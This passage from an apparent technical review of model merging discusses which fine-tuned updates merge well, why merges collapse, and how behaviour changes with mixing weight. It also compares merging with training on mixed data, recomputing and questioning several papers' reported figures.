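Rahamim and colleagues' main experiment used 1,931 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, each with eight possible answers. Llama-3.2-3B got 1,107 of them right unaided. For each of the other 824, the researchers trained a separate adapter on the Wikipedia page about the question's subject, and they kept the 639 adapters that corrected the answer. They then merged each adapter with 50 others and checked whether the merged model still got that adapter's question right. The scores did not follow the binomial distribution expected if all the adapters were equally likely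 to survive merging, so some adapters merge better than others.

The best predictor was the gap between the probability the base model gave the correct option and the probability it gave the option it wrongly preferred. Adapters merged better when this gap was small, perhaps because merging shrinks each adapter's update. In a plain average of 51 adapters, each contributes about 2 per cent of its update, which may be enough to correct a near miss but not a confident mistake. (Rahamim and colleagues mostly used KNOTS, a rule that aligns the adapters' directions before combining them, but the same reasoning applies to any rule that shrinks the updates.) Base knowledge may not be the whole explanation, though. Training had also raised the probability of the right answer more for the adapters that merged well, and a larger increase can still be enough to change the answer after it has been shrunk.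 The correlations don't separate these two explanations.

For whole tasks, they used 81 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, each at least 99 per cent accurate on its own task. Merges again did better on tasks that the base model was already good at, but part of this effect comes from how merges were scored. The score is the merged model's accuracy, so a task on which the base model scored 90 per cent would still get about 0.9 even if merging wiped out the update completely. The PopQA result doesn't have this problem, because the base model had answered all of those questions wrongly.

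Rahamim and colleagues tested whether partners matter by merging the PopQA adapters that had a perfect mergeability score with partners from each level of mergeability. The adapters' accuracy hardly changed, and the paper concludes that mergeability is mainly intrinsic to the update. The test is fairly weak, because adapters that had survived every random merge were the least likely to show a partner's influence, and because the experiment grouped partners by their own mergeability scores instead of by what they had learned.

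### Predictors that change with the merge rule

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reply to this view in *Demystifying Mergeability*. They fine-tuned CLIP image models on 20 classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs under five rules: averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and TSV, which makes the main directions of the two models' weight updates perpendicular before adding them. For each pair, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of the parent fine-tuned on it, then averaged the two ratios. They also measured 28 properties of each pair before merging, such as the angle between the updates and the distance between the two models' internal activations.

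The forecast was a weighted sum of these measurements. Zhou and colleagues chose the weights to maximise its correlation with the actual results, with a penalty that pushed unhelpful weights towards zero. They tested the forecast on tasks not used to fit the weights by setting aside all 19 pairs that included one task, fitting the weights on the other 171 pairs, and repeating this for each of the 20 tasks.

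| Merge rule | Correlation, ViT-B/16 | Correlation, ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| TIES | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Averaging | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DARE | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| TSV | 0.63 | 0.69 |

ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are two versions of the image model. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between pairs, and one of 0.70 for about half. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the numbers, so the forecast can be used to rank which pairs to try first but not to predict their accuracy.

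The most useful measurements differed between merging rules, with any two rules sharing 64 per cent of their top five on average. Averaging, DARE and TSV had the same top five, while task arithmetic and TIES shared a different set. For two parents, averaging is task arithmetic with a scale of 0.5, so the difference between those two rules can only come from the scale. This suggests that the strength of a merge matters as well as the method.

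Across all five rules and both models, merges turned out worse when the parents' gradients were far apart, that is, when the same small change to the weights would affect the two models' losses differently. Removing the six gradient measurements lowered the average correlation by 0.15 on ViT-B/16 and 0.13 on ViT-B/32. Computing these measurements takes only ten examples per task. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned new parents with a penalty on large gradients, merged accuracy rose by only 0.41 points. Gradient measurements have therefore been more useful so far for choosing parents than for improving them.

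The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The result for parents A and B can be written as

result(A, B) = overall mean + effect of A + effect of B + effect of the combination

Rahamim and colleagues average over A's merges with different partners, which estimates the effect of A but not of particular combinations. Zhou and colleagues use measurements of pairs, but these also carry information about the individual parents. For instance, the squared distance between two updates is the sum of their squared sizes minus twice their dot product, so for nearly perpendicular updates it depends almost entirely on the individual sizes. The held-out tests don't separate the effect of the pairing from the effects of the parents either, because all 19 pairs in a test share one task, and the other parent's own mergeability could explain why some pairs did better than others. Fitting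 one number per parent to the 190 results and measuring the remaining variation would show how much depends on the pairing, but neither paper reports this analysis.

Zhou and colleagues have better evidence that mergeability depends on the merging rule, and Rahamim and colleagues' data support this, since plain averaging produced more adapters with perfect scores than TIES or KNOTS. The settings also differ greatly. Merging dozens of single-fact adapters in a language model tests whether a small correction survives heavy dilution, while merging pairs of image classifiers tests whether two large skills can coexist.

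### Merge collapse and internal representations

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, studied the worst failures. They fine-tuned copies of several Qwen, Llama and T5 models on eight short language tasks from the GLUE collection, one copy per task, and merged all eight copies of each model at once. They also merged 25 random groups of eight public Mistral adapters. In about two thirds of these groups, the merged model scored more than 30 per cent below the original adapter on at least one task. Only one group produced a merged model that stayed within 10 per cent of the original adapter's score on every task.

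The losses were very uneven. The table gives the results of averaging the eight Qwen2.5-3B parents, along with a difficulty score explained below.

| Task | Parent's accuracy | After merging | Difficulty score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 88.4 | 86.2 | 1.47 |
| CoLA | 82.7 | 81.0 | 1.56 |
| QNLI | 92.6 | 85.0 | 1.68 |
| SST-2 | 95.4 | 93.7 | 1.72 |
| RTE | 90.3 | 85.2 | 1.73 |
| MRPC | 89.5 | 75.5 | 1.78 |
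| QQP | 84.2 | 62.6 | 2.51 |
| WNLI | 73.2 | 38.0 | 4.89 |

WNLI questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. The merged 3B model scored 38 per cent and the merged 14B model 12.7 per cent. These models must have given systematically wrong answers or failed to answer in the required form, which is different from forgetting the task.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the tasks matter and the merge rule hardly does, because they found highly statistically significant differences between tasks but no significant differences between rules. A non-significant result does not show that the rules are equivalent, and some of their scores differ greatly between rules. On MNLI, the 3B merge scored 86.2 per cent with averaging and 35.4 per cent with DARE.

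They then merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B parents to see what predicts the loss. Four measures of conflict between the updates, including the share of weights with opposite signs and the cosine, did not correlate significantly with the loss under any rule. The distance between the parents' hidden states, the internal signals a model computes from a text, correlated significantly with the loss under every rule except DARE. They measured this distance by running the parents on five examples from each task and comparing the signals in the last layer.

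Comparing p-values makes the contrast look sharper than it is. With 28 pairs, the reported p-values of 0.001 to 0.006 correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, while the best weight measure's p-value of 0.085 corresponds to about 0.33. The pairs also aren't independent, because they come from only eight parents.

The difficulty score in the table is 1 divided by a parent's average similarity to the other parents in its group. It identifies WNLI and QQP but is of little use for the other six tasks. In one group of Mistral adapters, the task with the highest score, 8.15, lost 76 per cent under averaging. But two other tasks lost 30 and 40 per cent with scores of only 1.62 and 1.94, while a task with a score of 2.78 lost 9 per cent. Because the similarities are scaled to the closest and most distant pair in each group, developers also can't carry a fixed threshold over to a new group.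 The score can still help them choose among candidates. In another group, replacing the task with the highest score cut the worst loss under TIES from 71 per cent to 18 or 19 per cent.

Cao and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for collapse. Let Δ be the distance between the hidden states of the two most dissimilar parents. By the triangle inequality, the hidden states of any merged model are at least Δ/2 from those of at least one of these parents, so the squared distance is at least Δ²/4. This bound is correct, but it does not explain collapse by itself, because hidden states can change a lot without changing the answer. The theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the parents has a low training loss, which, taken literally, rules out collapse.

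### Predicting collapse from the size of the updates

The four weight measures in that study are ratios and angles, so doubling the size of every update would leave them unchanged. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* that the overall size of the updates matters a great deal, although the predictor they propose measures disagreement.

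For each weight, they calculate the variance of the K parents' updates, which equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. If two parents change a weight by 0.9 and −0.3, the mean square is 0.45 and the squared mean is 0.09, so the variance is 0.36. If these differences are independent noise, a merge with total scale c retains c²/K of their variance, as in the derivation of the scaling law. The score is therefore

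score = c√(V/K)

where V is the variance averaged over the merged weights. The calculation takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with 7 billion parameters and requires no data.

Lee and colleagues call a merge destructive if its average score on six benchmarks is more than 10 points below the base model's, or if its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) exceeds 100. They call all their other merges harmless, and these scored within about a point of the base model or better. Being harmless in this sense is a much weaker requirement than keeping the parents' skills. It is also easy to meet under their default procedure, which shrinks every update to the size of the smallest, averages them, and then divides the average again by the number of parents. A merge of two parents therefore includes only a quarter of each shrunken update, and a merge of eight includes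 only 1/64.

They used nine merges to set the score's threshold at 0.0019, then predicted the outcomes of 14 more before testing them. Twelve predictions were correct, compared with the nine that would have been correct if they had predicted "harmless" every time. The score correctly identified all nine harmless merges and three of the five destructive ones. Two of those three destructive merges combined Qwen's code model with a descendant of its mathematics model, which made them similar to the mathematics–code merge used to help set the threshold.

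The third, a deliberate experiment, is the most convincing evidence in the paper. Lee and colleagues continued training two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the score was 0.0007 and the merge averaged 55.4, against 56.1 for the base model. They then trained both copies on another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each copy improved in its own domain, but the score rose to 0.0052 and the merge's average fell to 35.8.

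The score missed two failures. One was a merge of a mathematics model and a finance model, which averaged 37.0. The other was a merge of Qwen's code model with the instruction-tuned version of that code model, which averaged 39.3 against the base model's 68.1. These last two parents share most of their training, so their updates nearly agree and the variance is tiny. But the shared update is large, and the merge added only about half of it to the general base model. Wang had already found a steep rise in loss when interpolating between a smaller Qwen base model and its code version. A merge can evidently collapse because it stops partway along such a path, even when its parents don't conflict.

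In an appendix, Lee and colleagues compare their score with simpler ones. Replacing the variance with either the mean squared size of the updates or the squared size of their average separates the destructive merges from the harmless ones perfectly across all 22, with a gap of more than twentyfold between the two groups. Measures of disagreement in direction did worse than chance, because the updates in destructive merges tended to disagree less. The comparison was made after the results were known, so the size measures have not yet been tested on new merges, but they would have caught both of the score's misses. Update size was also related to mergeability among Rahamim and colleagues' 81 task adapters, where it averaged 1.15 in the least mergeable group and 0.57 to 0.73 in the others, although it predicted almost nothing for the single-fact adapters. Lee and colleagues' threshold applies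 only to the merging method they used, and all their destructive merges were of Qwen2.5 models.

### How the repair avoids collapse

For merges above the threshold, Lee and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM, which averages the updates and then moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount. The amount is larger in layers where the parents disagree more. If it is 0.5, an entry of 0.9 becomes 0.4 and one of −0.3 becomes zero. PRISM keeps at least about one entry in a thousand nonzero. If little of the disagreement comes from opposite signs, it leaves the average unchanged, so it would not have helped with either of the missed failures.

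When Lee and colleagues merged the 7-billion-parameter mathematics and code models, the average score over the six benchmarks was 49.5 with plain averaging at the default scale, 61.1 with TIES and 67.8 with PRISM. The base model alone scores 68.0. PRISM comes close to that score because it barely changes the base model; its update is 2.2 per cent as large as the plain average. As a check, they shrank the plain average to the same size without removing any entries, and it scored 68.1.

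PRISM's repair prevents a broken model but mostly doesn't combine the parents' skills, which was the reason for merging. On HumanEval, a set of coding tests, PRISM scored 65.9 per cent, about five problems more than the base model's 62.8 per cent. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 30.2 per cent, compared with 38.2 for the base model and 53.6 for the mathematics parent. With instruction-tuned parents, PRISM solved 48.8 per cent of HumanEval, compared with 57.3 for the base model and 81.7 for the code parent.

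### Gradual and abrupt changes along the mixing range

A developer can also look for a better mixing weight. How many values need testing depends on whether behaviour changes smoothly between them.

Accuracy sometimes rises steadily as a model's weights are moved towards those of a fine-tuned version. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tests this on the model of the same name, which reads a text and outputs a decision in a single pass. Along the straight line from the released weights to the fine-tuned ones, accuracy rose from 72.9 to 92.6 per cent without a dip, and the halfway model scored 6.9 points above the average of the two ends. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, changed less steadily. The average mismatch was 4.0 per cent for the fine-tuned version, but ranged from 2.9 to 31.2 per cent along the line.

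When the updates are large, accuracy can fall steeply. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics–code merge, the base model solved 83.8 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding the average update at a scale of 0.3 reduced this to 69.2 per cent. Accuracy was 23.0 per cent at a scale of 0.5 and 0.2 per cent at a scale of 0.7.

The clearest case of an abrupt change in behaviour comes from merging a model that reasons at length with one that answers directly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-4B in different proportions in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*. They counted how often an answer contained the marker that ends a separate reasoning passage. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, IFEval tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions.

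| Weight of Thinking model | AIME answers with marker, % | AIME accuracy, % | IFEval score, % | GPQA accuracy, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0 | 46.6 | 83.5 | 41.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 79.7 | 48.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 55.8 | 70.2 | 61.3 |
| 0.5 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 64.5 |
| 0.6 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 85.9 | 66.2 |
| 0.8 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 66.2 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 65.8 |

Mathematics and science scores rose fairly steadily with the weight, while the share of answers with a separate reasoning passage went from almost none at 0.4 to all at 0.6. Instruction-following dropped well below both parents before recovering. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to length limits in some of the instructions. The average IFEval answer grew from 1,174 tokens to 6,492 at a weight of 0.4, nearly always without a separate reasoning passage, then fell to 1,445 at 0.6. Long reasoning apparently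 emerged at a lower weight than the separation of reasoning from the answer.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, merged the same two models. They describe the change as smooth because accuracy rises steadily and the hidden state at the reasoning marker moves along a continuous path, with a correlation of 0.974 between its main direction and the mixing weight. But the share of answers with explicit reasoning, averaged over five mathematics tests, jumped from 0 per cent at a weight of 0.3 to 64 per cent at 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0.7.

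Smooth internal change and abrupt behaviour are compatible, because a model turns internal scores into a choice between tokens. Suppose that the log-odds of producing the marker rise in a straight line with the mixing weight λ:

share = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bλ))

Wu and colleagues' shares at 0.4 and 0.5 give log-odds of about −4.3 and 0.4, a rise of about 4.6 for each step of 0.1. Extending that line to 0.6 predicts a share of 99.3 per cent, and the measured share was 100.0 per cent. One check on three points is weak evidence, but it shows that the jump can be explained without a sudden change inside the model.

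The mixing weight at which the switch happens varies. In the 30-billion-parameter versions of the two Qwen models, Wu and colleagues place it between 0.5 and 0.8. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) tested weights from 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01 and found that the main gain in accuracy came at different weights for different benchmarks. For the larger model on AIME 2024, most of the gain came between 0.60 and 0.63. Whether a merged model reasons explicitly also depends on the prompt. At a weight of 0.5, Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter merge did so on 83 per cent of school problems but only about half of the competition problems. In a merge of two 7-billion-parameter models, the shares were 71 per cent and zero. Testing only on easy questions could therefore give the false impression that the merged model always reasons first, even on hard ones.

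Settings can matter as much as the mixing weight. TIES merges of the two smaller Qwen models used explicit reasoning in 65 per cent of AIME 2025 answers in Wu and colleagues' experiments and in none in Yang and colleagues'. Calculating the updates from a different base model was enough to lower Wu and colleagues' figure to 16 per cent. *M2A* (2026), which combines mathematical reasoning with the ability to act as an agent, reports that performance with task arithmetic, SLERP, TIES and DARE was highly sensitive to the mixing weight, and that the weight gave no reliable control over how the agent behaved.

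These jumps limit the most economical way of forecasting merges. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, test each parent and each equal-weight pair, and fit a quadratic formula to the results. For n parents, this takes n(n + 1)/2 tests, or 15 for five parents. The formula then predicts performance at any other combination of mixing weights, and they report accurate predictions for merges of several parents that they had not tested. For two parents with scores y₁ and y₂ and an equal merge with score y₁₂, the prediction at mixing weight w for the second parent is

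y(w) = (1 − w)y₁ + w·y₂ + (4y₁₂ − 2y₁ − 2y₂)·w(1 − w)

The formula, applied to Wu and colleagues' results at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, predicts a GPQA accuracy of 66.5 per cent at a weight of 0.6, close to the measured 66.2. At the same weight, it predicts 65.9 per cent for AIME, about 5 points too low, and 69.8 per cent for IFEval, about 16 points too low. It also predicts that 49 per cent of AIME answers would contain the reasoning marker at a weight of 0.4, but the measured share was 1.4 per cent. Jeong and colleagues designed the method for an aggregate of benchmark scores, in which such jumps may partly average out. A smooth curve through three widely spaced points cannot locate an abrupt change between them, so a developer who cares about one particular behaviour has to test it at the mixing weight of the final model.

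## Direct comparisons of merging weights and mixing training data

A developer who has the parent models' training data can fine-tune a single copy of the base model on all of it instead of merging. Several studies have compared the two methods, and their results depend on how much effort went into choosing the merge and how much into choosing the data mixture. Developers who intend to mix data can also use merged models to estimate, with little compute, which mixture to train on.

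### Why the two routes end at different weights

In joint training, each dataset can respond to what the other has done to the weights, whereas a merge combines updates that are already finished. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, estimate how far apart the two results are after a short run. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two datasets' losses at the base model (the directions in which the losses rise fastest), H₁ and H₂ the matrices of curvatures there, w the share of the first dataset, and s the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. To second order, joint training ends at

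θ₀ − s[wg₁ + (1 − w)g₂] + ½s²[wH₁ + (1 − w)H₂][wg₁ + (1 − w)g₂]

and a merge with mixing weight w ends at

θ₀ − s[wg₁ + (1 − w)g₂] + ½s²[wH₁g₁ + (1 − w)H₂g₂]

The terms in s are identical. Only joint training has the products H₁g₂ and H₂g₁, which describe how one dataset's steps change the other's gradient. For two datasets, the difference simplifies to

joint − merged = −½s² · w(1 − w) · (H₁ − H₂)(g₁ − g₂)

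It vanishes if the datasets have the same gradient or the same curvature, and it grows with the square of the length of training.

In the earlier example of two bowl-shaped losses, where the first bowl is nine times as steep, an equal merge ends at 0.5 and joint training at 0.9. The gap starts small and grows during training. Suppose the base model starts at 0 and the first parent's optimum is at 1. When that parent has covered a tenth of the distance, the merge is at 0.050 and a joint run of the same length is at 0.051. When it has covered nine tenths, the merge is at 0.45 and the joint run is at 0.65.

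This derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but Wang, Tian and colleagues, like most developers, train with a variant of Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Merging and joint training can therefore produce different weights after a single step. If the two datasets' gradients for a weight are 0.9 and −0.1, Adam's first step is about equally large for both parents but in opposite directions, so an equal merge leaves the weight roughly unchanged. Joint training uses the average gradient, 0.4, and moves the weight by a full step.

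### Safety and general data in six languages

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, made an early comparison on a language model, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23. They used safety data (hostile prompts with safe answers) and general-purpose prompts, both in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. They trained one model on the general data, one on the safety data and one on a mixture with 15 per cent safety data. They then compared merges of the first two with the third, the baseline.

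They did this once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate sample answers, and once with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers. GPT-4 judged the results. In the table, "harm" is the percentage change in harmful answers from the original model, so more negative is better. "Wins" is the percentage of general prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer to the original's.

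| Model | Harm, SFT | Wins, SFT | Harm, DPO | Wins, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General data only | −41.4 | 70.0 | −39.2 | 70.7 |
| 15% safety mix | −56.6 | 67.4 | −54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | −64.4 | 64.8 | −68.2 | 75.0 |
| Merge: average | −49.1 | 76.0 | −48.6 | 75.0 |
| Merge: SLERP | −58.2 | 72.6 | −57.8 | 78.0 |
| Merge: TIES | −45.2 | 74.9 | −65.1 | 63.6 |
| Merge: DARE-TIES | −56.1 | 70.0 | −55.9 | 78.5 |

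Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging outperforms mixing, but only three of their eight merges beat the 15 per cent mix on both measures: SLERP under both training methods and DARE-TIES under DPO. Seven of the eight won more of the general comparisons than the mix did, but only four reduced harm more.

The baseline also got less tuning. Aakanksha and colleagues searched over five values for the parents' contributions (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1) for every merge rule, but they kept the main baseline at 15 per cent safety data and didn't train a mixture with 30 or 50 per cent. Under DPO, the model trained only on safety data beat the 15 per cent mix on both measures, which suggests that a mixture with more safety data would have been a stronger baseline. No merge reduced harm as much as that safety-only model, although SLERP and DARE-TIES won more of the general comparisons.

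Results also vary widely between languages. In English, the mix reduced harm more than any of the eight merges. SLERP's lead under SFT comes from Hindi, where SLERP cut harmful answers by 65.1 per cent and the mix cut them by 47.3 per cent. Across the other five languages, the mix cut them slightly more than SLERP, by 57.9 per cent against 56.8 per cent. The general test uses the same 200 prompts in every language, so differences of a point or two in wins also mean little.

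Another result is hard to reconcile with the table, where both averages did clearly worse than the mix on harm. When Aakanksha and colleagues varied the mixing weight in a plain average, a weight of only 0.3 on the safety parent was enough to reduce harm more than the mix did. Perhaps the search picked weights that favoured general quality, in which case a different choice would have reversed the comparison on both measures.

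Another of their experiments is a fairer test, because both methods used the same data in the same proportions. They trained one model per language, each with 15 per cent safety data, merged all six with TIES, and compared the result with a single model trained on all six languages. The merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more, and its win rate in the general comparisons was up to 3.8 points higher. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models gave better results than merging all six, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on general quality, so adding more models made the merge worse even here.

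Developers can also train a model after merging. When Aakanksha and colleagues merged the SFT models with SLERP and then trained the result with DPO, harmful answers fell by 61.2 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent when they trained each parent with DPO before merging. But the win rate was also lower, at 74.0 per cent compared with 78.0 per cent.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

In a later paper with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave data mixing a fairer test by building the mixture in three ways. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on ten preference datasets, and either set the proportions by rules of thumb, selected examples with a reward model (a model that scores answers), or selected them with a measure of conflict between datasets. For merging, they trained five parents on different groups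 of the datasets and combined them under 13 rules, including their own method, RESM. RESM refines TSV by giving different weights and ranks to the parents' updates in each layer.

They scored each model by its percentage improvement over the original on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, averaged over the three.

| Method | Gain on Llama, % | Gain on Mistral, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture: rules of thumb | 3.85 | 0.18 |
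| Mixture: reward model | 7.68 | 1.21 |
| Mixture: conflict measure | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Merge: average | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| Merge: task arithmetic | 2.83 | 0.60 |
| Merge: TIES | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Merge: DARE-TIES | 5.10 | 1.58 |
| Merge: TSV | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| Merge: RESM | 14.97 | 3.36 |

On each model, only four of the 13 merges beat the best mixture, and only TSV and RESM beat it on both models. Comparing the best of 13 merges with the best of three mixtures also favours merging. A developer who picked a common merge rule without testing others would probably have got worse results than with the conflict-based mixture.

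However, the Llama figures for that mixture may be too high, because its averages for helpfulness and harmlessness don't match the individual test scores in the same table. For example, the harmlessness scores of 92.1 and 50.1 average 71.1, but the table gives 73.2. If the individual scores are right, the mixture's gain is about 8.8 per cent instead of 10.16, and seven of the 13 merges have larger gains.

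Half of the "harmlessness" score comes from OR-Bench, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look suspicious. The original Llama model scored 27.0 on it, the conflict-based mixture 50.1 and TSV 67.8. On SaladBench, the test of safe behaviour, TSV scored 89.4, below both the original model (91.2) and the mixture (92.1). So TSV's harmlessness gain, which accounts for about 11 of its 13 points of overall gain, came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests. That is an improvement, but the merge did not make the model safer against harmful requests.

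The results for helpfulness and honesty were mixed. The conflict-based mixture was more helpful than every Llama merge, even after its average was corrected. On Mistral, all three mixtures scored higher for honesty than all 13 merges, although all of these models were slightly less honest than the original. One Llama parent, trained on data about both helpfulness and harmlessness, gained 9.68 per cent by itself. Eight of the merges that included it gained less.

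### Loss and compute

The scaling-law study by Wang and colleagues also compares merging with joint fine-tuning. They report that merged models approach the loss of jointly trained ones while using negligible computation. Their results are on a normalised scale, which helps in comparing domains but doesn't show how large the remaining gap is in nats.

The merge step takes little compute. Combining nine parents took 13 to 16 minutes of GPU time at 32 billion parameters and 38 to 49 minutes at 72 billion. Merging at all seven model sizes took a total of 1.1 to 1.4 GPU-hours, depending on the rule.

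But those figures leave out the training of the parents. The nine datasets contain about 236,000 examples, and each parent was trained for two passes over its own dataset. A joint run with two passes over the combined data would process the same number of examples, so the two methods take about the same computation when a developer has no trained parents and wants one model. Merging saves computation when the parents already exist, or when the developer wants to try many combinations. Nine datasets have 511 possible combinations, and each dataset belongs to 256 of them. Training a separate model on every combination would therefore take 256 times as much computation as training the nine parents.

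### Merged models as trials of dataset combinations

Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025), in *Merge to Mix*, use this saving to choose training data. Their method assumes that a merge of separately trained parents will do well on a task when a model trained on the same combination of datasets would also do well. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on each available dataset, with the same settings.
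2. Average the weights of every possible combination of these copies.
3. Test each average on validation examples from the target task.
4. Take the datasets behind the best average and fine-tune a new model on them together.

To check the assumption, Tao and colleagues also trained a model on every combination of datasets, which the method is meant to avoid. For images, they used CLIP and eight classification datasets, treating each in turn as the target and the other seven as possible training data, which gives 127 combinations for each target. For language, they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, six mostly Japanese datasets (63 combinations) and nine target skills. They fine-tuned the language models with IA3, which trains only a small set of multipliers on the model's internal signals.

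The correlation between the accuracy of the merged models and that of the models trained on mixed data, averaged over targets, was 0.78 for images and 0.57 for language. Tao and colleagues left out single datasets, for which the two models are identical. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between combinations. An alternative predictor, the similarity between the training data and the target task, had correlations of just 0.19 and 0.17. This similarity was measured by the cosine between the base model's internal representations of them.

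| Average test score | Images | Language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the chosen combination | 0.524 | 0.489 |
| Trained on all datasets | 0.472 | 0.418 |
| Trained on the most similar datasets | 0.483 | 0.394 |
| Trained on a random combination | 0.417 | 0.395 |
| Trained on the best combination in validation | 0.568 | 0.512 |

(The second row is recalculated from the scores for individual tasks, because the averages in the paper, 0.482 and 0.403, don't match them.)

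The method clearly helps, but the language results are weaker evidence about mixtures than they seem. On six of the nine skills, the chosen merged model and the model trained on the chosen data have exactly the same score, almost certainly because the best "combination" was a single dataset. Nearly all of the improvement over training on all the data came from those six skills, so the method was mostly useful for identifying datasets to leave out.

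On the other three skills, it chose a real mixture. Training on that mixture slightly beat training on all the data for information extraction (0.856 to 0.839) and syntactic analysis (0.577 to 0.564). For translation, the merged model scored 0.211, but the model trained on the same datasets scored 0.176, below the 0.197 from training on all the data and no better than the original model's 0.177.

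A merged model's score can also understate the damage done by training on a data mixture. On four of the image tasks, fine-tuning CLIP on any combination of the other datasets made it worse. On the task of recognising car models, the original scored 59.6 per cent, the best merge 57.8 per cent, and the model trained on the chosen datasets 42.8 per cent. A developer who used the merge to predict the effect of training on the mixture would expect a loss of about 2 points, when the actual loss was about 17. Averaging shrinks each fine-tuned model's update, which would explain why the merge stays closer to the original model's performance. In such a case, it is sensible to keep the merge or not to fine-tune at all.

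### Merged models as trials of data proportions

Merge to Mix only determines whether to include each dataset. MergeMix, a method by Wang, Tian and colleagues, also sets the proportions. It is for mid-training, a stage between a model's original broad training and its final fine-tuning, in which developers use large amounts of selected data to strengthen particular abilities. The researchers divided their data into mathematics, code, instruction data, and web and other text, and used a model with 8 billion parameters, of which about 1.4 billion are active for any one token.

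First, they trained one parent on each of the four domains for 5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. They averaged the parents with 40 different sets of mixing weights and tested each merged model on benchmarks for mathematics, code, knowledge, language and reasoning. They then fitted an ensemble of decision trees to these results to predict the benchmark scores for any other set of mixing weights. They used it to find the mixing weights with the best predicted average score, and built and tested that merge to check the prediction. Finally, they used these mixing weights as the data proportions in a 200-billion-token training run.

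In a first test with only mathematics and code, Wang, Tian and colleagues compared nine merges with nine models trained on the corresponding mixtures. The two sets of scores rose and fell together as the proportions changed, but with a consistent gap between them, so they use the merges only to rank mixtures, not to predict their scores. The merged models' curve was also smoother, so it may miss abrupt changes in the trained models, although they think the smoothing removes noise from individual training runs.

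For the four domains, the ranking was checked against 12 full training runs on different mixtures. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the merges and the full runs put all 12 mixtures in the same order.

| Benchmarks | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Overall | 0.92 |
| Knowledge | 0.98 |
| Reasoning | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.84 |
| Code | 0.80 |
| Language | 0.72 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 12 runs. The 0.72 for language is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.25 to 0.9. The overall figure is more precise, and it is much higher than the language correlation in Merge to Mix. But the two correlations measure different things, because MergeMix ranks proportions of four broad domains by an average over dozens of benchmarks, while Merge to Mix predicts scores on single skills from small and quite different datasets.

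The final model averaged 58.4 on the benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for proportions that the company's data team had tuned by hand and 54.2 for using each domain in proportion to its size. The half-point advantage over hand tuning is small for a single pair of runs. The data team had also set the proportions within each domain, such as the share of programming contests in the code. When MergeMix set those as well, the average was 58.2. MergeMix's main benefit is therefore matching hand tuning with far fewer resources.

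Wang, Tian and colleagues calculate that MergeMix uses 100 times fewer training tokens than the manual search, because its four parent models took 20 billion tokens in total and the ten manual runs took 2 trillion. This counts only the search, and MergeMix still needs a run of 200 billion tokens afterwards, whereas the best manual run is already a finished model. Producing a finished 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 220 billion tokens with MergeMix and 2 trillion with the manual search, a factor of about nine. The difference would be larger if the manual search took more trials. They also applied MergeMix's proportions to a 16-billion-parameter model without a new search, and again got better results than with the manual proportions.

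The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It predicts that merging and joint training agree when training is short, as it was for the parents, but the final run was 40 times as long as any of theirs. The 12 full runs are therefore better evidence for the method than the derivation is. Somewhat reassuringly, when Wang, Tian and colleagues repeated the search from the current weights halfway through a long run, they got almost the same proportions as the first time.

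The rankings could still fail where the datasets affect each other strongly. A merge lacks the products H₁g₂ and H₂g₁, so the trial can miss an ability that only joint training produces. It can also miss a harmful trait that comes from a small part of one dataset, because the search maximises an average of benchmark scores, which the trait may not change. A developer can use merges to narrow hundreds of possible mixtures to a few, but still has to test the model trained on the chosen mixture for behaviour that the benchmarks don't measure.

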